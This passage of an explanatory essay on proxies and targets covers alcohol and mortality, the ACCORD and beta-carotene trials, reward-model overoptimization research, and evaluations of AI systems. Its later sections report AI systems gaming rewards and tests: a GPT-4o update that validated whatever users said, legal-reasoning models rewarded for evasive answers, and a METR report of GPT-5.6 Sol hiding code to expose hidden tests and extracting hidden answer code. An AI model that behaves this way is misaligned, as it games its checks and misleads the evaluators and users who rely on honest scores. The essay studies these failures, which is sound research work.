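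In *Health effects associated with alcohol consumption*, Dai, Nicholson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 843 studies of 20 diseases. The risk of ten cancers rose with intake. For ischaemic heart disease, which is caused by blocked arteries, the curve was U-shaped. The risk was lowest at 52 g of alcohol a day, 30% below that of non-drinkers, and did not exceed the non-drinkers' risk until 99 g a day. The interval around the lowest point ran from 61% below the non-drinkers' risk to 25% above it, and the team gave this evidence one star out of five.

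A minimum at 52 g is nearly four American drinks a day. Biddinger and colleagues found several-fold higher cardiovascular risk from 21 drinks a week, or 42 g a day. The two methods disagree most where the ordinary studies show the greatest benefit, so at least one must be badly wrong there.

Studies that separate types of non-drinker repeatedly find that the risk of death differs between them. In a Danish study, *Identifying drinking patterns in a middle-aged population*, men who had given up alcohol had a 64% higher risk of death than men who drank little. A German study, *Alcohol abstinence and mortality in a general population sample of adults*, found no significant difference in mortality between light drinkers and healthy abstainers with no history of risky drinking or daily smoking.

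Defenders of the J-curve point to its consistency. According to *Interpreting the Evidence on Wine Consumption and Health*, mortality is lowest at about 5–15 g of alcohol a day for women and 10–20 g for men, and the pattern is stronger for wine than for beer or spirits. The review attributes this difference to something in wine itself, but it could equally be due to the people who drink wine, if they are richer or eat better.

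*The Unfinished Debate on Wine and Other Alcoholic Beverages* recounts that the Global Burden of Disease project declared in 2018 that the safest amount of alcohol was zero. In 2022 the project moved to age-specific advice, under which older people at high risk of heart disease might gain from light drinking. The change reflects the population being advised as much as the data. When heart disease risk follows a J-curve and cancer risk rises steadily with drinking, total deaths can follow either shape, depending on which disease threatens the population more.

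### Blood sugar in the ACCORD trial

Doctors judge how well diabetes is controlled by HbA1c, the percentage of haemoglobin in the blood that has sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over two to three months. In a British study published in 2000, each percentage point lower HbA1c was associated with 21% fewer diabetes-related deaths, with no sign of a level below which the benefit stopped. It therefore seemed sensible to lower HbA1c to the normal range, below about 6%.

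The ACCORD trial tested intensive blood sugar lowering in 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes who had heart disease or a high risk of it. Researchers randomly assigned half to a glycated hemoglobin target below 6% and half to the standard target of 7% to 7.9%. Within a year the median levels were 6.4% and 7.5%. In 2008 the researchers stopped the intensive treatment early, after an average of 3.5 years, because 257 patients in that group had died, against 203 in the standard group. The death rate was 22% higher with intensive treatment (95% interval 1% to 46%), although that group had fewer non-fatal heart attacks.

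A British study of about 48,000 patients, published in 2010, found that mortality was lowest at an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of about 7.5% and higher on either side. This may be only an apparent reversal, because illness and weight loss can themselves lower blood sugar. Frail patients may therefore be overrepresented at the low end, just as sick former drinkers are among abstainers.

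In the intensive group of the ACCORD trial, Matthew Riddle and colleagues reported in 2010, the risk of death rose steadily as average HbA1c went from 6% to 9%. It exceeded the risk under standard treatment only among patients who stayed above about 7%. The excess deaths were therefore concentrated in people whose blood sugar stayed high despite aggressive treatment, whereas if low blood sugar had been the cause, patients with the lowest levels should have died most often. This evidence is weaker than the trial's main comparison because patients were not randomly assigned to the HbA1c levels they reached, but it counts against a reversal in which lowering blood sugar too far raises the risk of death.

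A side effect of the treatment is a more likely cause of the extra deaths. Patients on intensive treatment took more drugs and more insulin. They were three times as likely to have a severe episode of low blood sugar that needed medical help (10.5% against 3.5%), and twice as many gained more than 10 kg. Researchers have not identified which part of the treatment caused the harm, and a later analysis suggested that the severe episodes did not explain the extra deaths. The drugs were like the impurity in the enzyme assay, because patients could not get the lower blood sugar without them.

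The size of the harm is also uncertain. A trial that stops when a difference looks alarming will on average overstate it, for the same reason that the best of several estimates tends to be too optimistic. The ADVANCE trial, which reported in the same year, treated 11,140 patients and lowered HbA1c to 6.5% with intensive treatment, against 7.3% in the comparison group. There were 7% fewer deaths with intensive treatment, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

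### Beta-carotene and lung cancer

The body turns beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots, into vitamin A. By the early 1980s, many studies had found that people who ate more beta-carotene, or had more of it in their blood, were less likely to develop cancer, especially lung cancer. Three large trials then tested beta-carotene supplements.

| Trial | Participants | Daily dose | Lung cancer | Deaths |
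|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBC, Finland (1994) | 29,133 male smokers | 20 mg | 18% more | 8% more |
| CARET, United States (1996) | 18,314 smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers | 30 mg, with vitamin A | 28% more | 17% more |
| Physicians' Health Study, United States (1996) | 22,071 male doctors, 11% of them smokers | 50 mg every other day | 82 cases against 88 on placebo | No difference |

In ATBC, 474 of the men who took beta-carotene developed lung cancer over five to eight years, compared with 402 of those who did not. CARET's organizers stopped the trial 21 months early. Everyone on active treatment in CARET took both beta-carotene and vitamin A, so its result cannot show which of the two caused the harm, but ATBC tested beta-carotene separately.

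The supposed benefit of beta-carotene was probably never causal. Men in ATBC's placebo group who started with more beta-carotene in their blood developed less lung cancer, as the earlier studies had found, even though the supplements had an unfavourable effect in the same trial. People with high blood levels eat more fruit and vegetables and tend to smoke less, and smoking also lowers the level. A high level was therefore a good marker of who would stay healthy, not the cause of their better health.

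Beta-carotene may still benefit people who lack it. In a trial of nearly 30,000 poorly nourished adults in Linxian, China, a daily mixture of beta-carotene, vitamin E and selenium reduced deaths by 9%. Because the three were given together, the reduction can't be credited to beta-carotene alone.

Unlike the benefit, the harm to smokers appeared in trials that assigned doses randomly, and it appeared in two of them. It may be a true reversal, since the supplements in ATBC raised blood levels more than tenfold, far beyond what the men's diets had produced. In an experiment from 2000 on ferrets exposed to cigarette smoke, a dose equivalent to 6 mg a day for a person gave slight protection against precancerous changes in the lung, while one equivalent to 30 mg made them worse. This result may not apply to people, and no trial has given smokers a range of doses from low to high, so the human data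 would fit about as well with a supplement that harms smokers at every dose.

### What separates the solid cases from the doubtful ones

| Claimed reversal | Did researchers assign the dose? | Is there a known mechanism? | Did it appear again? | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substrate inhibition | Yes | Yes, a second molecule blocks the enzyme | Yes, in many enzymes | Real |
| Hormesis | Yes | Sometimes | For some organisms and effects | Real in places, unproven as a rule |
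| Hormone-like chemicals | Yes, in cells and animals | Yes, in cells | Less often in whole animals | Real in cells, disputed in animals |
| Alcohol and mortality | No | Proposed | Yes, but with shared biases | Doubtful |
| Low blood sugar | Only the treatment | None confirmed | Not in ADVANCE | Probably a side effect |
| Beta-carotene in smokers | Yes | Partly, in ferrets | Harm in two trials | Harm real, its shape unknown |

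Assigning doses matters most, because it keeps illness or wealth from affecting which dose a person gets. But ACCORD assigned drugs and a target, and doctors controlled only the drugs. A trial shows the effect of changing a proxy in one particular way, and changing it another way might have a different effect.

A mechanism supports a real reversal only if it leads to the outcome being measured. Alcohol raises HDL cholesterol, and many people thought this explained how it could protect the heart. Kassaw and colleagues point out that trials and genetic studies have found no evidence that raising HDL prevents heart disease. For an enzyme, by contrast, the blocked molecules directly account for the lower speed.

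Dozens of studies have found the alcohol J-curve, but most counted former or occasional drinkers as abstainers, so their agreement could come from a shared mistake. A long trial that assigned people to drink moderately or abstain would avoid this mistake. The US National Institutes of Health began such a trial but discontinued it, as Biddinger and colleagues note.

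## Learned reward models: an attempt to measure both effects at once

Researchers who train language models can optimize a proxy as far as they like and record the target at every step. In 2022, three OpenAI researchers did this for many proxies and tried to divide the shortfall into a part due to error and a part due to a changed relationship.

### How a reward model turns judgements into scores

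People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns from many such choices to give every answer a number, so that preferred answers tend to score higher. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%.

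Developers then optimize a language model against these scores. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developers keep the one that scores highest. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

The score is the proxy (M), and the answer's actual quality is the target (G). A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it can misjudge answers unlike those in its training data. The comparisons are also imperfect, since people sometimes pick an answer that only looks right. In *Lecture 9* of his course on this kind of training, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy".

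### A gold model in place of people

Measuring how the target changes under optimization requires judging answers at every stage, which is expensive with human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

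They measured how far optimization had moved the language model by the KL divergence. If Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and P(x) is the probability under the optimized model, then:

KL = sum over all x of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

The KL divergence is zero if the optimized model is identical to the original, and it grows as the optimized model more often gives answers that the original rarely gave. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Because it behaves like a squared distance, Gao and colleagues used its square root, d.

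As optimization continued, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fitted the average gold score R, which starts at zero:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between methods and may vary with the proxy. The next table uses the best-of-n formula with made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

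| Answers sampled (n) | d | Gold score without the β term | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/2β, with a value of α²/4β. With the values in the table, the peak score is 1 at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 147 answers. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the peak score, but it is the distance at which the peak occurs.) For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β log d, so the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

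Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to 60,000. The formula still predicted the gold scores well, but the larger n raised the maximum d only from 2.4 to 3.2. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and more training data also reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A language model of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one of 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

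The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts can be erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a remark about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a remark about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model gave the pothole answer a higher score than the sponge, so it is itself an imperfect proxy for human judgement. The experiment measures only the gap between the small models and the gold model. Gao and colleagues say its main limitation is that it does not capture the gap between labels and human intent.

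### One coefficient for each effect

Gao and colleagues connect the coefficients to two kinds of Goodhart's law. They prove that a normally distributed gold score with independent normal noise gives the same kind of straight line as the university's exam. This holds approximately even for non-normal noise confined to a narrow range. The measured gold scores did turn down, so either the noise violates these assumptions or something other than noise caused the downturn.

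They expect extremal Goodhart to be the main cause of the downturn and of the β term. In ordinary answers, for example, greater length may always go with better quality, so the reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the training data, and at those lengths the relationship no longer holds.

They interpret α as a sign of regressional Goodhart. Proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to d, so the difference between their slope and α would measure how much of the optimization went into selecting noise. If the proxy score rose by 1 for each unit of d and α were 0.64, 36% of the apparent gain would be error from the start, as in the exam.

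This reading leads to a prediction about retraining. Suppose developers divide the optimization into k rounds, collect fresh judgements before each and train a new reward model. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, each round covers d/k and contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). The total over k rounds is:

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k and does not change the α term, so it should reduce the extremal loss but not the regressional one. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 4, one round gives a gold score of 1.23 and four rounds give 4. Under the formula, the gold score also grows without limit as k increases, so the formula must fail for large k, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

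### Do the two effects separate?

In online discussion of the paper, one reader doubted that the effects of Goodhart's law separate so neatly. The reply was that this is partly true: noise that meets the proof's assumptions separates cleanly, but the rest does not.

There are also mathematical reasons why α in the reinforcement learning formula cannot measure random error alone. The formula is infinitely steep at d = 0, so α is the gold score at d = 1, not the initial rate of improvement. Its value also depends on the unit of d. Switching from natural logarithms to base 2 multiplies d by about 1.2, and since log(1.2d) = log 1.2 + log d, part of the β term moves into α while the curve stays the same. The best-of-n formula does not have this problem.

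Another difficulty is that Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy's scores to match the gold model's preferences on a validation set, much as the university shrank exam scores. With a constant relationship and normal error, shrunken scores have no average shortfall, so ordinary noise does not easily explain a gap between the slopes that remains after rescaling.

Each coefficient can also reflect the effect attributed to the other. Rare but very large errors bend a curve downwards even when the error rule stays constant, and that bend would appear in β. A feature that accompanies quality without causing it would lower α even if the measurement contained no noise. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that such causal failures would look much like regressional ones in their experiments.

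The downturn is well established, because the researchers chose the amount of optimization and measured the gold score at each level. How much each cause contributes remains uncertain. A second reward model could help, as a second exam did. Lambert describes how the AI company Anthropic split its preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimized against one and scored the results with both. The difference between the two scores estimates the error specific to one half of the data. It does not capture errors that both models share, such as a bias toward long answers learned from the same human judges.

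### Measuring the tails of reward models

If independent, light-tailed error explained the gap between proxy and target, optimization should not have lowered the target. Kwa and colleagues therefore measured how often reward models give extreme scores.

Developers often penalize KL divergence during training to keep the language model close to its starting point. Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection can fail when scores are heavy-tailed. If the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, raising the frequency of scores above 1,000 to one in a thousand lifts the average score by at least 1 and produces a KL divergence of only about 0.013. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, the same change produces a KL divergence of about 500.

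The researchers tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens (words or pieces of words), and also gave the larger one 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. They plotted the scores against normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which settles on a stable value if a tail is heavy. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did the larger model's scores for the chatbot's text. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

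Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the team also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highly. The best one scored only about 2.2 and was extraordinarily unlikely. A chatbot that produced it 1% of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35 from its ordinary behavior. At the same KL divergence, it could restrict itself to roughly the best one in 630,000 of its ordinary answers and raise its average score far more. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it does not rule out a heavy tail.

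Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but we can't tell from them whether the errors are independent of the target. In the university's reversal, for example, the error, M − G, includes the cube of the exam score, so it is heavy-tailed and depends on the target. A plot of the exam scores, which are normally distributed, would show neither problem.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence arises when optimizing for high error brings out features in the answers that people dislike. They also mention other possible reasons for the downturn that Gao's team found. For example, OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones did not. Running both measurements on the same reward models would help decide between these explanations, but nobody has done so yet.

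### What researchers have found since

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), also fits results from methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. The paper measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer, so it again used an AI system in place of human judges.

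Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the best achievable gold score depends on the amount of training data. Their argument is that C comparisons involve at most 2C answers and reveal nothing about the others, so no method can do better than pick the best of the answers compared. If gold scores are normal with standard deviation σ, the gain over the starting model is at most:

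σ × √(2 × the smaller of KL and log(1 + 2pC))

Here p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once KL exceeds the logarithm, more optimization cannot raise this ceiling. A plateau can therefore come from a shortage of information even if the underlying relationship does not change. The bound does not explain a fall in the gold score.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gain depends on the number of comparisons, C, used to train the proxy. They used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, with C ranging from 600 to 300,000. The peak gain grew roughly in proportion to √(log C). Exact proportionality would mean a rise of about 40% across that range. This formula fitted far better than growth in proportion to C or √C, but for the smallest proxy log C fitted almost as well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The evidence for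 diminishing returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the relationship with human judges.

The prediction about retraining has some support. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found that over-optimization tends to decrease over successive rounds, although some ways of starting each round often fail to recover from early damage. The paper attributes the improvement to reward models that come closer to the true preferences each time. Such models could have less ordinary error as well as less extremal error, so the result does not confirm that retraining leaves α unchanged. It is evidence against the claim in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that the divergence is a "structural instability" of methods that rely on a proxy, at least if that means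 a fixed instability.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, best-of-n avoids the severe failure possible under a KL penalty. It does so because it makes any answer at most n times as likely as before, a cap similar to the one in quantilization. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) models the tail separately for each prompt, which implies that the same amount of selection can be safe for one prompt and harmful for another.

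Optimization sometimes finds a kind of answer whose quality the proxy never tracked. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a small study of legal reasoning, the reward depended on surface features of the answer and did not penalize refusing to commit. The paper proves that non-committal answers then earn the most reward. On 84 held-out questions, training raised the proxy score but not the number of correct answers. The effect was weakest on questions about consumer contracts, where the prompt already contained dense legal language and evasion gained less.

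These studies also leave open how harmful a failure would be. In what Kwa's team calls "catastrophic Goodhart", outcomes return to the baseline, which may be tolerable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers a world whose present state is far better than the one an arbitrary objective would bring about. In that world, falling most of the way to the arbitrary objective's level counts as a catastrophe, even though nothing goes below the baseline.

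*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimization starts to do harm. The best-of-n experiment is a partial counterexample, since a formula fitted at low d predicted the gold scores at higher d. But the researchers had gold scores for the early part of the curve, while developers who rely on human judges have far fewer such measurements.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how other checks can miss the problem. According to Lambert, the training included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the other rewards. The updated model validated almost anything users told it. Standard benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the update, though expert testers felt something was off. OpenAI withdrew it after three days. User approval in the trials probably had the same bias as the ratings, which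 would mean it was not an independent check. Lambert concludes that optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it. That is a fair rule of thumb but not a law, because with independent normal error the target would keep rising.

### When a higher score comes from cheating

The non-profit METR estimates how capable an AI system is from the length of the software tasks it can do, measured by how long people need to do them. Its "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three very different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

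| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same setup. It does not consider any of the three figures robust.

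According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so the two larger estimates lie far outside the observed range. Discarding the suspect runs does not solve this, because it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those runs as failures probably understates the model's ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks honestly, while any cheating that METR missed would make the estimate too high.

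For a single run, cheating resembles a gross error. A "success" obtained by reading the answer is almost no evidence of whether the model could do the task, and the model's ability is the same under all three scoring rules. Unlike random errors, however, these errors only raise the score, and repeating the test repeats them if the model finds the same loophole again. A second measurement would be useful only if the loophole were closed.

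Across models, this looks more like a change in the relationship between measured success and ability. The relationship that held for models that rarely cheated no longer holds for this one, because exploiting the environment now produces enough of its successes to multiply the estimate by about 24. METR notes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, so the change does not happen at a fixed horizon.

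Gao and colleagues classified such behaviour separately, as adversarial Goodhart, in which the optimized system manipulates the proxy. They thought their own models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might fail once models became capable enough. METR did not train GPT-5.6 Sol on its tasks, so the behaviour must have come from elsewhere. Lambert reports similar exploitation of graders and test programs when developers use reinforcement learning on tasks that software can check.

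METR still had to judge how capable the model was, so it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. The trend acts as a prior, like the distribution of ability that the university used to shrink exam scores. It makes a sudden jump to 270 hours look implausible, but it would also lead evaluators to discount a real jump of that size.
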